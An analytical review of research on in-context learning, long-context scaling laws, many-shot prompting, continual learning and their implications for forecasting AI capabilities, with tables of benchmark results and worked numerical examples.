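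Larger Cerebras-GPT models were also trained on more text, so results from this family alone can't separate the effect of parameters from the effect of data. The Pythia models were all trained on the same amount of text, and their exponents had the same signs as those for Cerebras-GPT, which makes size a likely cause. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that scale strengthens both copying and a filter that rejects statements in conflict with stored knowledge, and that the filter doesn't reject a random word because it presents no such conflict. They didn't examine the models' internals to test this explanation.

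*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much a context raises the probability of a whole response in 20 newer models from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. This effect generally decreased with size, from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 in the one with 32 billion parameters. But with false contexts, it rose slightly with size on the same collection of facts that Kukreja and colleagues used. The two papers measure different things, but their conflicting results are a reason not to assume that the fourfold improvement on false claims extends to current models.

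Resisting false claims isn't always desirable either. Someone who gives a model a revised law or the rules of an invented game wants it to accept statements that contradict its training.

### Thousands of examples

Longer contexts let researchers put whole training sets into a prompt. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, did this with 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on five classification tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types. Accuracy on several tasks was still rising after 2,000 examples. In a version with an 80,000-token context, going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised average accuracy by 36.8 points.

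Some of this gain comes from including more of the labels in the context. Ten examples can cover at most 10 of the 77 types of bank question. If all types were equally common, 100 random examples would cover about 56 of them, and 1,000 would include about 13 of each.

The next table gives the best accuracy each version reached. For the last column, BM25, a word-matching search method, chose the examples most similar to each question from the full training set.

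| Task | Labels | Random examples, 4,000-token context | Random examples, 80,000-token context | Similar examples, 4,000-token context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 82.3% | 90.0% | 90.8% |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4% | 77.2% | 78.8% |
| NLU | 68 | 76.9% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4% | 88.1% | 93.2% |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9% | 89.3% | 87.6% |

On four of the five tasks, a short prompt with well-chosen examples did better than a prompt up to 20 times as long with random ones. This suggests that a long prompt helps mainly because it is more likely to contain an example similar to the question. On the bank questions, the advantage of searching for similar examples over using random ones shrank from 51.5 points with one example to 4.9 points with 1,500.

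Bertsch and colleagues tested this explanation by limiting attention between the examples. They divided the examples into blocks and let each block attend only to itself, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt. The question could still attend to everything. With blocks of 50 examples, the model kept 95 per cent of its normal accuracy on the bank questions. If it had been building a general rule from all the examples together, cutting most of the links between them should have lowered accuracy more. Some comparison between nearby examples was still necessary, since accuracy fell almost to zero with blocks of fewer than 10. Grouping examples with the same label also lowered accuracy, by 25.7 points on Clinic-150 with 1,169 examples.

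Looking up similar cases is a real form of learning from context, because the labels in the prompt determine the answer. But it won't help with a question that resembles none of the examples.

Adding examples also has limits when labels are hard to tell apart. *LongICLBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on six tasks with 28 to 174 labels, giving one to five examples of each label. When classifying bank customers' questions, most models improved with more examples but gained little after the third for each label. The hardest task, Discovery, is to choose which of 174 linking words or phrases belongs between two sentences, and its examples take 10,000 to 50,000 tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 14 per cent and every other model scored close to zero. BERT, a much smaller and older language model, reached 87 per cent after fine-tuning.

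The two papers conflict less than they seem to. In both, more examples helped on the bank questions, the only dataset they share. Bertsch and colleagues point out that scores on Discovery were close to zero with any number of examples, so the task doesn't show what a longer context adds. These results are for models from 2024.

On the task with 151 labels, the performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters levelled off early, though both gave fewer invalid labels as the number of examples rose. A strong model may have little left to learn about a simple task after a few hundred examples. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) reports that, on harder long-context tasks, Mistral-Large and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters lost more accuracy than some smaller models as the context grew. The models came from different developers, so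 differences in long-context training could easily have mattered more than size.

### Learning without similar examples

Agarwal and colleagues tested tasks for which lookup should be less useful. In one, Gemini 1.5 Pro read 20 binary digits and had to write "odd" or "even" after each one, according to how many 1s had appeared so far. There are about a million possible sequences, so even 8,192 examples cover less than 1 per cent of them, and changing one early digit reverses every later answer. Increasing the number of examples from a few to 8,192 raised the share of entirely correct answers by 36 percentage points.

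The rule is easier than it looks because the model can see its previous answer, which it only has to keep after a 0 and switch after a 1. Scoring whole sequences also makes the gain look sharper than the change in accuracy per digit. If mistakes were independent, getting each digit right 86 per cent of the time would give 5 per cent of sequences correct, and 95 per cent per digit would give 36 per cent. Still, the model did better than a small transformer trained from scratch on 20 times as many examples.

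On another task, the model had to classify lists of 16, 32 or 64 numbers by a hidden linear rule. Its accuracy rose with more examples and nearly matched a nearest-neighbour method's, which gives each new list the most common label among the five most similar examples. The model could therefore have been looking up similar examples without learning the linear rule.

More examples also improved Gemini 1.5 Pro's translation from English into Bemba and Kurdish, languages for which it had little training data. Increasing the number of translated sentences in the prompt from one to 997, about 85,000 tokens, raised its score on a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations by 15.3 points for Bemba and 4.5 for Kurdish. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, started well below GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus on Bemba, but with 997 examples it overtook GPT-4 Turbo and matched Claude 3 Opus.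 A model's few-shot score therefore doesn't determine how much it will gain from a long prompt. Since none of these developers had disclosed full training details, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from size.

### Why loss is a limited guide to tasks

Agarwal and colleagues also compared task scores with loss on correct answers. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, accuracy improved up to about 125 worked examples and then fell. Accuracy also fell on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, when the number of examples increased from 125 to 250. The loss did not rise with either drop in accuracy. When examples from MATH came before problems from GSM8K, a collection of easier problems, accuracy improved with more examples while the loss hardly changed.

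This is partly because a mathematics problem has many correct solutions. The loss measures how well the model predicts one written solution word by word, while accuracy measures whether it reaches the right answer by any route. For instance, human-written examples gave a lower loss on human-written solutions, but examples the model wrote itself often gave better accuracy.

Some of the gain from these prompts may not involve learning. On MATH, a long list of problems without solutions worked at least as well as the same problems with solutions. The problems presumably helped the model recognise what kind of reasoning to use, since there were no solutions to copy.

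A fall in loss on ordinary text is even less direct evidence of learning on tasks. Yin and Steinhardt found that the in-context learning score and few-shot accuracy depend largely on different attention heads. Loss is a better guide when each question has one short answer and the loss is computed only on that answer.

### A learner with a prior over tasks

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a curve for exactly this case, the probability of a correct answer after n examples. They treat the model as a learner that knows several possible tasks and starts with a prior, a probability for each task before it sees any examples. Every example then shifts its belief towards the tasks that predicted the example well. With one demonstrated task and one alternative, the law is

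p(n) = (ρ₁ × P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂ × P₂^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₁ × P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂ × P₂^(Kn)).

Here ρ₁ is the prior for the demonstrated task and P₁ is the probability of a correct answer if the model is certain of that task. The alternative has prior ρ₂ and gives the same answer a probability of P₂. The efficiency K measures how much the model learns from each example.

Suppose the demonstrated task has a prior of 10 per cent, P₁ is 0.8, P₂ is 0.2 and K is 1. Each example then multiplies the odds of the demonstrated task by 0.8 / 0.2, or 4:

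| Examples | Belief in the demonstrated task | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 31% | 38% |
| 2 | 64% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% |
| 4 | 97% | 78% |

If K were 0.5, the model would need twice as many examples to reach the value in each row. A lower prior would delay the rise, and P₁ sets the ceiling at 80 per cent. A larger model could therefore improve through a higher K, a higher prior or a higher P₁, but only a higher K means that it learns more from each example.

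The law could also reconcile the results on reversed labels and false claims. Suppose a large model gives a strange rule a prior of 1 in 10,000, and each example multiplies the rule's odds by 4. After one example the rule is still very unlikely, but after seven its probability is above 60 per cent. The same model could therefore reject one false sentence but follow 32 consistent examples. This is only a possible explanation, because Arora and colleagues didn't fit the law to either experiment.

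The law was first tested on small GPT-2-style models trained on artificial sequences from five known sources. Only models with more than two layers learned from context. The fitted priors were roughly equal, as expected, because the five sources were equally common in training. The efficiency coefficient K rose with the length of each example, particularly in larger models. Validation loss was 1.333 nats with four layers and 1.330 with 8, 12 or 16, so models with almost the same loss can differ in efficiency.

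When fitted to only the first 5 per cent of each curve, the Bayesian law predicted the rest with a typical error of 4.9 per cent of the average probability. The error was 6.2 per cent for a simple power law and larger for two other curves. This advantage disappeared on seven released Gemma and Llama models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters. On a mix of tests that included multiple-choice reasoning, all four curves had average errors of 16 or 17 per cent, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. The Bayesian law's error also varied irregularly with model size. It was lowest, at 6.9 per cent, for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and highest, at 29 per cent, for Gemma with 2 billion, while the 405-billion-parameter Llama had an error of 8.9 per cent. These errors measure how well the curve fits and provide no evidence that K rises with size in released models.

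The law also can't describe accuracy that peaks and then falls, as it did on MATH. Arora and colleagues left out the last 10 per cent of each model's context because many models got worse there. The law also assumes that the model already has the right task among its possibilities, so it describes something closer to recognizing a task than to learning a new one. But general strategies such as "give the label of the most similar example" might also count as possibilities, and these would work on many new tasks.

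### Predicting scores from compute and context

Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, predict the task score directly, without going through loss. Writing F for the computation used in training and n for the length of the prompt in tokens, their formula is

score = [1 − exp(−A × (F / F₀)^α)] × [1 − exp(−B × (n / n₀)^β)] × penalty.

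The first factor rises with training compute and the second with context, and both level off at 1. The penalty is close to 1 while the prompt fits within the model's context limit and drops sharply to zero beyond it. The other symbols are constants fitted separately for each task.

They fitted the formula to 12 versions of Llama 2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters and context limits of about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, giving each up to 511 examples. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula's average error was 0.010 for arithmetic, 0.037 for common-sense questions and 0.007 for translation. It also predicted the scores of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters to within about 0.03. It was much less reliable for a model from another family, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, which scored 0.26 higher than predicted on common-sense questions.

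With the published constants, the compute factor for arithmetic is about 0.13 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.16 for the 13-billion-parameter model. If more examples raise the context factor from 0.5 to 0.8, both models' scores rise by 60 per cent, which is a gain of about 4.0 percentage points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger one.

The formula multiplies the two factors, so it produces this pattern whatever the data look like. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that larger models learn more from examples. To test that, researchers would have to let the constants in the context factor differ by model size and check whether the fit improved. Both model sizes were also trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so nearly all the variation in compute came from parameter count, and the fit doesn't measure the effect of more training data.

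The context factor levels off at different lengths for different tasks. Arithmetic kept benefiting from extra examples the longest, while common-sense questions and translation needed only a few. On common-sense questions and translation, model versions with a longer context limit did slightly worse on prompts of the same length. Montgomery and colleagues suspect this was due to the extra training text, which was mostly English books, though the best training context also varied by test in Uzunoglu and colleagues' experiments.

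### Accepted and effective context length

These Llama 2 models also show how far the length a model accepts can exceed the length it uses well. Their training is public and nearly identical apart from size. To reach the 128,000-token limit, both had 400 extra steps on long sequences, about 3.4 billion tokens, or less than 0.2 per cent of their total training. Their accuracy on RULER, which hides information in long inputs, fell steadily as the inputs grew:

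| Input length, thousands of tokens | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.6% | 81.9% | 4.3 |
| 8 | 66.3% | 68.4% | 2.1 |
| 16 | 55.2% | 58.6% | 3.4 |
| 32 | 43.9% | 48.4% | 4.5 |
| 64 | 38.3% | 44.7% | 6.4 |
| 128 | 12.9% | 16.3% | 3.4 |

The larger model did better at every length, but its lead didn't clearly widen as the context grew. In Qiao and colleagues' experiments, however, a larger transformer gained far more on RULER than on short tests. Their models trained on 16,000-token sequences from the start, while the models here saw long sequences only briefly at the end of training, which might not be enough for a larger model to learn to use its extra capacity at long range.

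A model's effective length depends on the cut-off used to define it. If the cut-off is half the model's accuracy at 4,000 tokens, effective length appears to double, from 32,000 tokens for the smaller model to 64,000 for the larger. But the smaller model missed the cut-off at 64,000 tokens by only half a point.

Accuracy was especially poor near the limit. On 64,000-token inputs, the 7-billion-parameter version with a 64,000-token limit scored 22.5 per cent, compared with 38.3 per cent for the version with a 128,000-token limit. Developers may therefore need to train a model on inputs much longer than those they want it to handle.

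### Learning new rules from the prompt

Finding a fact in a long input is easier than learning a set of rules and applying them. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder ability with 1,899 tasks based on 500 documents averaging about 10,000 tokens. Experts invented the material, altered existing facts or used very obscure ones, so that models would have to learn from the document. For example, one document describes the legal system of a fictional country, and the model has to decide cases under it. GPT-5.1 solved less than 1 per cent of the tasks when it was not given the documents.

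In results that Dou and colleagues published in February 2026, ten leading models given the documents solved an average of 17.2 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.1 did best, with 23.7 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so these scores show the state of the art only as of early 2026.

The scoring is also strict, because a model must pass all of the roughly 17 yes-or-no checks on a task to solve it. A model that passed each check independently 92 per cent of the time would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Checks on the same task probably tend to pass or fail together, so the true pass rate for each check may be lower, but GPT-5.1's score of 23.7 per cent doesn't mean that it failed to learn three quarters of the material.

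Models did worst when they had to discover a rule from experimental data or a simulated environment. They solved about 12 per cent of these tasks, roughly 6 percentage points less than in the categories that state the rules. This gap is consistent with the difference between looking up a relevant example and inferring a general rule from many examples.

In most failures, the model ignored or misapplied information in the document. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) supports this diagnosis, tracing 95.5 per cent of the requirements it examined to the task or its document, and 71.6 per cent to an explicit statement. Twelve existing methods for helping models use the documents did little better than supplying the full text. In *CLBench-V*, a similar test that includes images, the best of six recent models scored 0.28 out of 1.

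Scores on *CL-bench* also fell as inputs got longer, by more than 20 points for Claude Opus 4.5 between the shortest and longest groups. Longer inputs may also contain harder tasks, so length isn't necessarily the whole cause. Isolating the effect of length would require adding irrelevant text to the same tasks and retesting the models.

These results don't show how much scale contributes. GPT-5.2 scored 18.1 per cent, 5.6 points below the older GPT-5.1, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size or training data of either. More reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent with no change to its weights. A family like Pythia or PaLM, whose models differ in size but were trained the same way, would be a much better test. Small models might solve too few tasks for the differences to show, though, unless researchers also counted the individual checks passed.

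## What this implies for forecasting capabilities

Forecasters often use a future model's expected loss to predict what it will be able to do. For tasks with long inputs, average loss isn't enough to make that prediction, because each of the three views of in-context learning leads to a different forecast from the same loss.

### What each view predicts

Suppose today's model predicts a company's paperwork with a loss of 2.6 nats, or 2.2 nats with the company's handbook in its context, and a larger successor has a loss of 2.2 nats without the handbook.

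If larger models learn more from their context, the successor's loss should fall below 1.8 nats when it is given the handbook. Long inputs would then become more useful with each generation, and performance on tasks that depend on them would improve faster than tests with short inputs suggest.

If the gain from context is fixed early in training, the handbook lowers the successor's loss by the same 0.4 nats, to 1.8. The successor does the company's work better only because its loss was already lower before it read the handbook. Forecasters should then expect first attempts at unfamiliar work to keep improving, but not expect future models to learn more between the first attempt and the thirtieth than current models do.

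If context competes with stored knowledge, the result depends on how the developer trained the successor. The handbook might lower the loss by only 0.1 nats for a model that already knows most of its contents. A model fine-tuned on questions with relevant documents might gain more than 0.4 nats from the handbook but do worse without it, as Uzunoglu and colleagues' experiments suggest. A trend through past models then holds only while developers keep training them similarly, and forecasters should give news about training data as much weight as news about size.

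### Why one average loss can mislead

Suppose the reducible loss (the part above the floor) falls with an exponent of 0.05 for predictions early in a text and 0.08 for late ones. Both kinds start the same distance above their floors, and nine predictions in ten are early. These numbers are invented, and the table shows how much reducible loss remains as scale increases:

| Increase in scale | Early predictions | Late predictions | Average |
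|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 times | 79% | 69% | 78% |
| 10,000 times | 63% | 48% | 62% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% | 33% | 48% |

Early predictions would need a nearly 1,600-fold increase to improve as much as late ones do from a hundredfold increase. Yet a single power law with an exponent of 0.053 matches the average column to within half a percentage point, so a forecaster who saw only the average would have no reason to suspect two different trends. That power law would predict that 61 per cent of the reducible loss for late predictions remains after a 10,000-fold increase, but the true figure is 48 per cent.

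As with the Llama 2 fits, a larger exponent doesn't always mean a larger reduction in loss. If early and late predictions both start 1 nat above the floor, a hundredfold increase lowers the early loss by 0.21 nats and the late loss by 0.31, so the in-context learning score rises by 0.10. If the late predictions instead start 0.5 nats above the floor, their loss drops by only 0.15 nats and the score falls by 0.05.

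The exponents may also change. In one of Qiao and colleagues' small models, the exponent for long-context predictions shrank during training. The horizon theory also implies that these predictions stop gaining more than earlier ones once the model can use all the text before them. Forecasters should therefore extrapolate the long-context exponent over a much shorter range than the average one.

### Short questions and long projects

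The average in this example gives nearly the right forecast for a short question, which depends on early predictions. Long projects depend more on late predictions, and small differences can add up over many steps.

Suppose a project has 100 steps that must all go right, the model gets each step wrong 1 per cent of the time, and this error rate falls in proportion to the reducible loss. Initially, the project succeeds 37 per cent of the time. After a hundredfold increase in scale, it succeeds 45 per cent of the time if errors follow the early exponent and 50 per cent if they follow the late one. On a single-step question, the model would be right 99.2 per cent of the time with the early exponent and 99.3 per cent with the late one.

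Real error rates may not fall in proportion to loss. Reducing loss by 0.31 nats on the token that decides an answer multiplies that token's probability by 1.36. A right answer that had a probability of 1 per cent rises to 1.4 per cent, so the model will still almost always get it wrong, while one that had 40 per cent rises to 54 per cent and becomes more likely than all the alternatives together. A model can also correct its own mistakes or compound them, and loss on ordinary documents does not measure either.

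General capability scores have a similar limit. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its capabilities index.

### What forecasters expected in 2020 and 2021

Forecasters noticed the problem with late tokens soon after Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws. In a 2020 online discussion of a possible "AI overhang", a gap between the AI that people could already build and the AI they had built, one participant argued that later tokens need more parameters to reach a given loss. The participant warned that the main scaling laws treat this effect as roughly zero, and that such approximations often fail in some cases.

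Measured loss falls with token position at every model size, which suggests that the 1,024th token is easier to predict on average than the 256th. A scaling law fitted to the average loss across positions can still give wrong forecasts for late tokens, whether they are harder or easier than average.

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2021) accepted that loss would keep falling with scale and that a model with low enough loss would have a large share of human abilities, but doubted that loss would fall fast enough. The abilities people care about most might depend on a final small reduction in loss that no affordable increase in scale would achieve.

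The training loss also pushes a model to improve most where it is worst, so extra capacity spreads thinly over every kind of text. So nostalgebraist expected larger models to make fewer mistakes on tasks small models could sometimes do, but not to gain new strengths.

The same essay questions what few-shot scores measure, because a model has to guess which task the prompt's author has in mind and then do it, and larger models get better at both. In experiments by another blogger, janus, GPT-3 often failed at translation without examples because it didn't attempt to translate. The examples mostly showed GPT-3 that it should translate, which it could already do. On this account, larger models do better without examples and need them less. This explanation fits translation well, but not Pan and colleagues' later tests with arbitrary labels, where extra examples helped large models far more than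 small ones.

Nostalgebraist no longer endorsed all of the essay by the time it appeared. An added note mentions early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, in which performance on some tasks jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

### Whether context and notes can replace weight updates

Since 2025 much of the debate has been about continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills after release. Developers could update a model's weights as it works, but this often damages what the model already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that learning in context might be enough. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, calculated in 2025 that a context of 15 million tokens would hold 500 days of work at 30,000 tokens a day.

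That estimate assumes the work is mostly text. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that if an agent records its screen, 1 million tokens cover about half an hour of work and 10 billion cover eight months. With only text and audio, about 40 million tokens might cover many months.

Written notes would need far less space. The LessWrong post *When Memories Get Good*, from early 2026, proposes that a model finish each task by writing short memories, which stay in its context, and longer documentation, which it can look up. Suppose a model has a context of 1 million tokens and needs half of it for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then a new version of the model may be available to take over the notes and compress them.

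Models don't yet write such notes well, because they have to predict what information a fresh copy of themselves will lack. The post suggests training them to do it. New copies would use the notes to attempt both similar and unrelated tasks, and the reward would depend on all their scores, with a penalty for longer notes.

In the discussion of the post, Nesov replied that models aren't on course to learn hard skills in context. In Nesov's view, they can look things up with skills they already have, but they can't study some chess games and then play like the best humans. The post's author answered that Claude can learn an invented game from its rules and a few examples, play it "somewhat", and improve if it writes down its mistakes. Nesov's standard was higher and included becoming fluent in a new specialised theory and gaining skills that notes can't usefully describe.

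Nesov thinks the obstacle is that developers lack a method for training a model to fill a large memory with such skills, and doubts that further scaling of pretraining will produce one. Nesov doesn't see storage as the obstacle, and estimates that current hardware could give each user 85 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold these skills, for about $10 per million tokens.

Others in the same discussion took positions in between. One compared notes to a person's notebook, which helps with details but doesn't turn a beginner into an expert. Another thought companies could fine-tune models for a profession, then a firm, then a department, leaving only the last details to the context. A third described pretraining and in-context learning as additive and perhaps even synergistic, contrary to the view that they compete.

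Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a stronger objection in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* in March 2026. He argues that the only practical way to get the result of millions of steps of a learning algorithm is to run those steps and change the weights. In his view, a longer context wouldn't help, because the ideas a model would need are far outside the hypotheses it can consider. In Arora and colleagues' Bayesian law, this would amount to a prior of practically zero on those ideas, which no number of examples could overcome.

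The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel inferred something similar from how AI companies behaved. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that companies wouldn't train their models in skills such as making PowerPoint slides if they expected the models to learn well on the job. Their behavior is weaker evidence, since training a common skill once may be more efficient than having every copy learn it.

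Some researchers expect weight updates after release to become practical. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that they may be closer than people assume. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in the October 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so he has a commercial interest in this claim. If he is right, forecasts that assume fixed weights will underestimate what models learn after release.

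### Two tests of learning from practice

Two benchmarks from July 2026 are relevant to this debate, and their results seem to conflict. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) had models play an obscure card-based game, Earthborne Rangers, up to 30 times. The researchers gave the models the rulebook and a card database and encouraged them to take notes. Only the last fifth of the games counted, so the models had reason to experiment first.

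Newer models scored higher than older ones from the start, but there was very little sign that any model improved with practice. This matches the forecast of a better start with no extra gain from context. The models tried few kinds of deck and kept making the same tactical error. They took 2.1 points of "fatigue" (the game's version of damage) per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. A written strategy guide added 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21, and a later, more detailed guide helped more. So the models could use good strategy advice to some extent but didn't discover it themselves.

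Epoch AI's October update reports that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the researchers then banned. This was learning from experience if the model found the card by comparing decks over several games, but another case of a better start if it picked the card out of the database before the first game.

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* provides contrary evidence. Its agents work on realistic tasks over very long runs, and their average performance rises along an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of time. The rate of improvement has roughly doubled every three months across successive models. The tasks give agents informative feedback, which may explain much of the difference from the board game. But an agent can also improve its result by trying many solutions and keeping the best, without getting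 better at finding them. To distinguish learning from this kind of search, researchers could give the agent a new task of the same kind and see whether its starting score is higher than it was on the first task.

### How dated predictions have fared

In 2021 nostalgebraist predicted that larger models wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. That looks wrong for the models of 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. But GPT-6 Astra differs from GPT-2 in much more than size, so the result doesn't show what scaling alone would have achieved.

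*A Bear Case*, from March 2025, predicted that reinforcement learning would make models reliable in some fixed environments but that they would "reliably fall flat on their faces" elsewhere. The ARC-AGI-3 result is strong evidence against this prediction. The board-game results of July 2026 fit it better, at least for the models available then.

Nesov predicted in 2025 that if the length of context models can actually use failed to improve, the first public signs would probably come in 2026. Another participant in that exchange doubted that models could use more than a few hundred thousand tokens and wanted to see new results on RULER, a long-context test.

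The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Scores on *CL-bench* fell as inputs got longer, but Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than its predecessor on multi-week projects with thousands of files. Under the usual Elo formula, a model with that lead wins about 63 per cent of direct comparisons. Neither test keeps the task the same while adding text, so neither answers Nesov's question.

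The maximum context length of language models has grown less steadily than forecasters expected. Epoch AI estimated that it was growing 30-fold a year, which would take it from 1 million tokens to 30 million in that time. But Epoch's own example of a modern model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted 1 million tokens, half as many as the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. In early 2026, *When Memories Get Good* still treated 1 million as the current limit. Cost is one reason. Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a context of 10 million tokens but didn't release it because it was expensive to run.

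Predictions about continual learning itself are harder to score. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted developers would solve it satisfactorily in 2026. The EdgeBench trend supports his prediction, but the board-game results are evidence against it. *When Memories Get Good* predicted that notes would become "quite useful" over 2026 and 2027, and GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 with only its own notes, described below, partly supports this.

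### What else changes between released models

A trend across released models reflects both scale and everything else that developers changed. The ARC-AGI-3 results show how large the effect of those other changes can be. ARC Prize tested the same model, GPT-6 Astra, in two setups. In one, the model kept only the notes it chose to write. In the other, it also kept its hidden reasoning from earlier requests, and the system compressed long conversations.

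| Reasoning effort | Own notes only | Hidden reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The weights were the same in every run, so none of this variation comes from parameters or pretraining. The model's score depended heavily on how long it reasoned when it had only its own notes, but hardly at all when its earlier reasoning was preserved. If a developer had started preserving earlier reasoning at the same time as it introduced a larger model, people could easily have attributed the improvement to size. The notes evidently left out much of what the model had worked out, which is a problem for anyone who expects notes to replace weight updates.

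Tools and retrieval can have similar effects. A participant in the discussion of notes describes Recursive Language Models, a method that stores a long input outside the model's context and lets the model search it with code or pass pieces to copies of itself. The method improved results on long-context tasks, even when the whole input would have fit in the context. With GPT-5, the median cost was similar, but each run took several times as long. Such a system can handle longer inputs even though the underlying model is no better at using a long context.

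Post-training also affects how models use their contexts. Epoch AI credits reinforcement learning with much of the recent improvement, and instruction fine-tuning changed how PaLM models treated unfamiliar labels without changing their size. Architectural changes, such as a new position encoding or a form of attention that needs less compute, can change how much earlier text a model can use. When GPT-6 Astra improved on long projects, its hallucination rate on a separate test also fell from 92 to 51 per cent, so it may have done better partly because it invented fewer facts.

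### Measurements to ask for

Forecasters could ask developers for the following measurements. The first two need a family of models that differ only in size, while outside testers could make most of the others on released models.

| Measurement | Results that should change the forecast |
|---|---|
| Loss by position on the same long texts, in models of several sizes | If the gap between sizes keeps widening after the 500th token, even in copies with invented names, expect faster progress on long inputs. If it stays flat, expect a better start and the same gain. |
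| Early and late exponents, fitted without the largest model and then tested on it | If the late exponent still predicts well, extrapolate early and late losses separately. If it has shrunk, lower the forecast for long inputs. |
| Accuracy on invented rules, with and without the document that explains them | If the gain from the document grows with size, expect larger models to learn more from new material. If only the score without it grows, the tasks may not be new. |
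| Scores over repeated attempts, compared with runs in which testers delete the notes each time | If newer models improve faster with their notes, expect more learning on the job. If only first attempts improve, forecast those alone. |
| Scores of a fresh copy given its own notes, an expert's notes or none | If its own notes help as much as the expert's, notes may replace weight updates for that kind of work. If only the expert's help, expect progress to depend on better note-writing. |
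| Scores on one task as testers add irrelevant text | If scores hold up to about 15 million tokens, a model could use more than a year of written work. If they drop after a few hundred thousand, expect it to depend on search and notes. |
| Gain from context before and after post-training | If it changes sharply, trust trends across releases less and give more weight to how developers train. |

Testing whether a model improves over repeated attempts takes many runs. If scores on a 21-point game vary by about 3 points from one attempt to the next, a single run of 30 games can't reliably detect a total improvement of less than about 4 points. Averaging ten such runs would lower that threshold to a little over 1 point.
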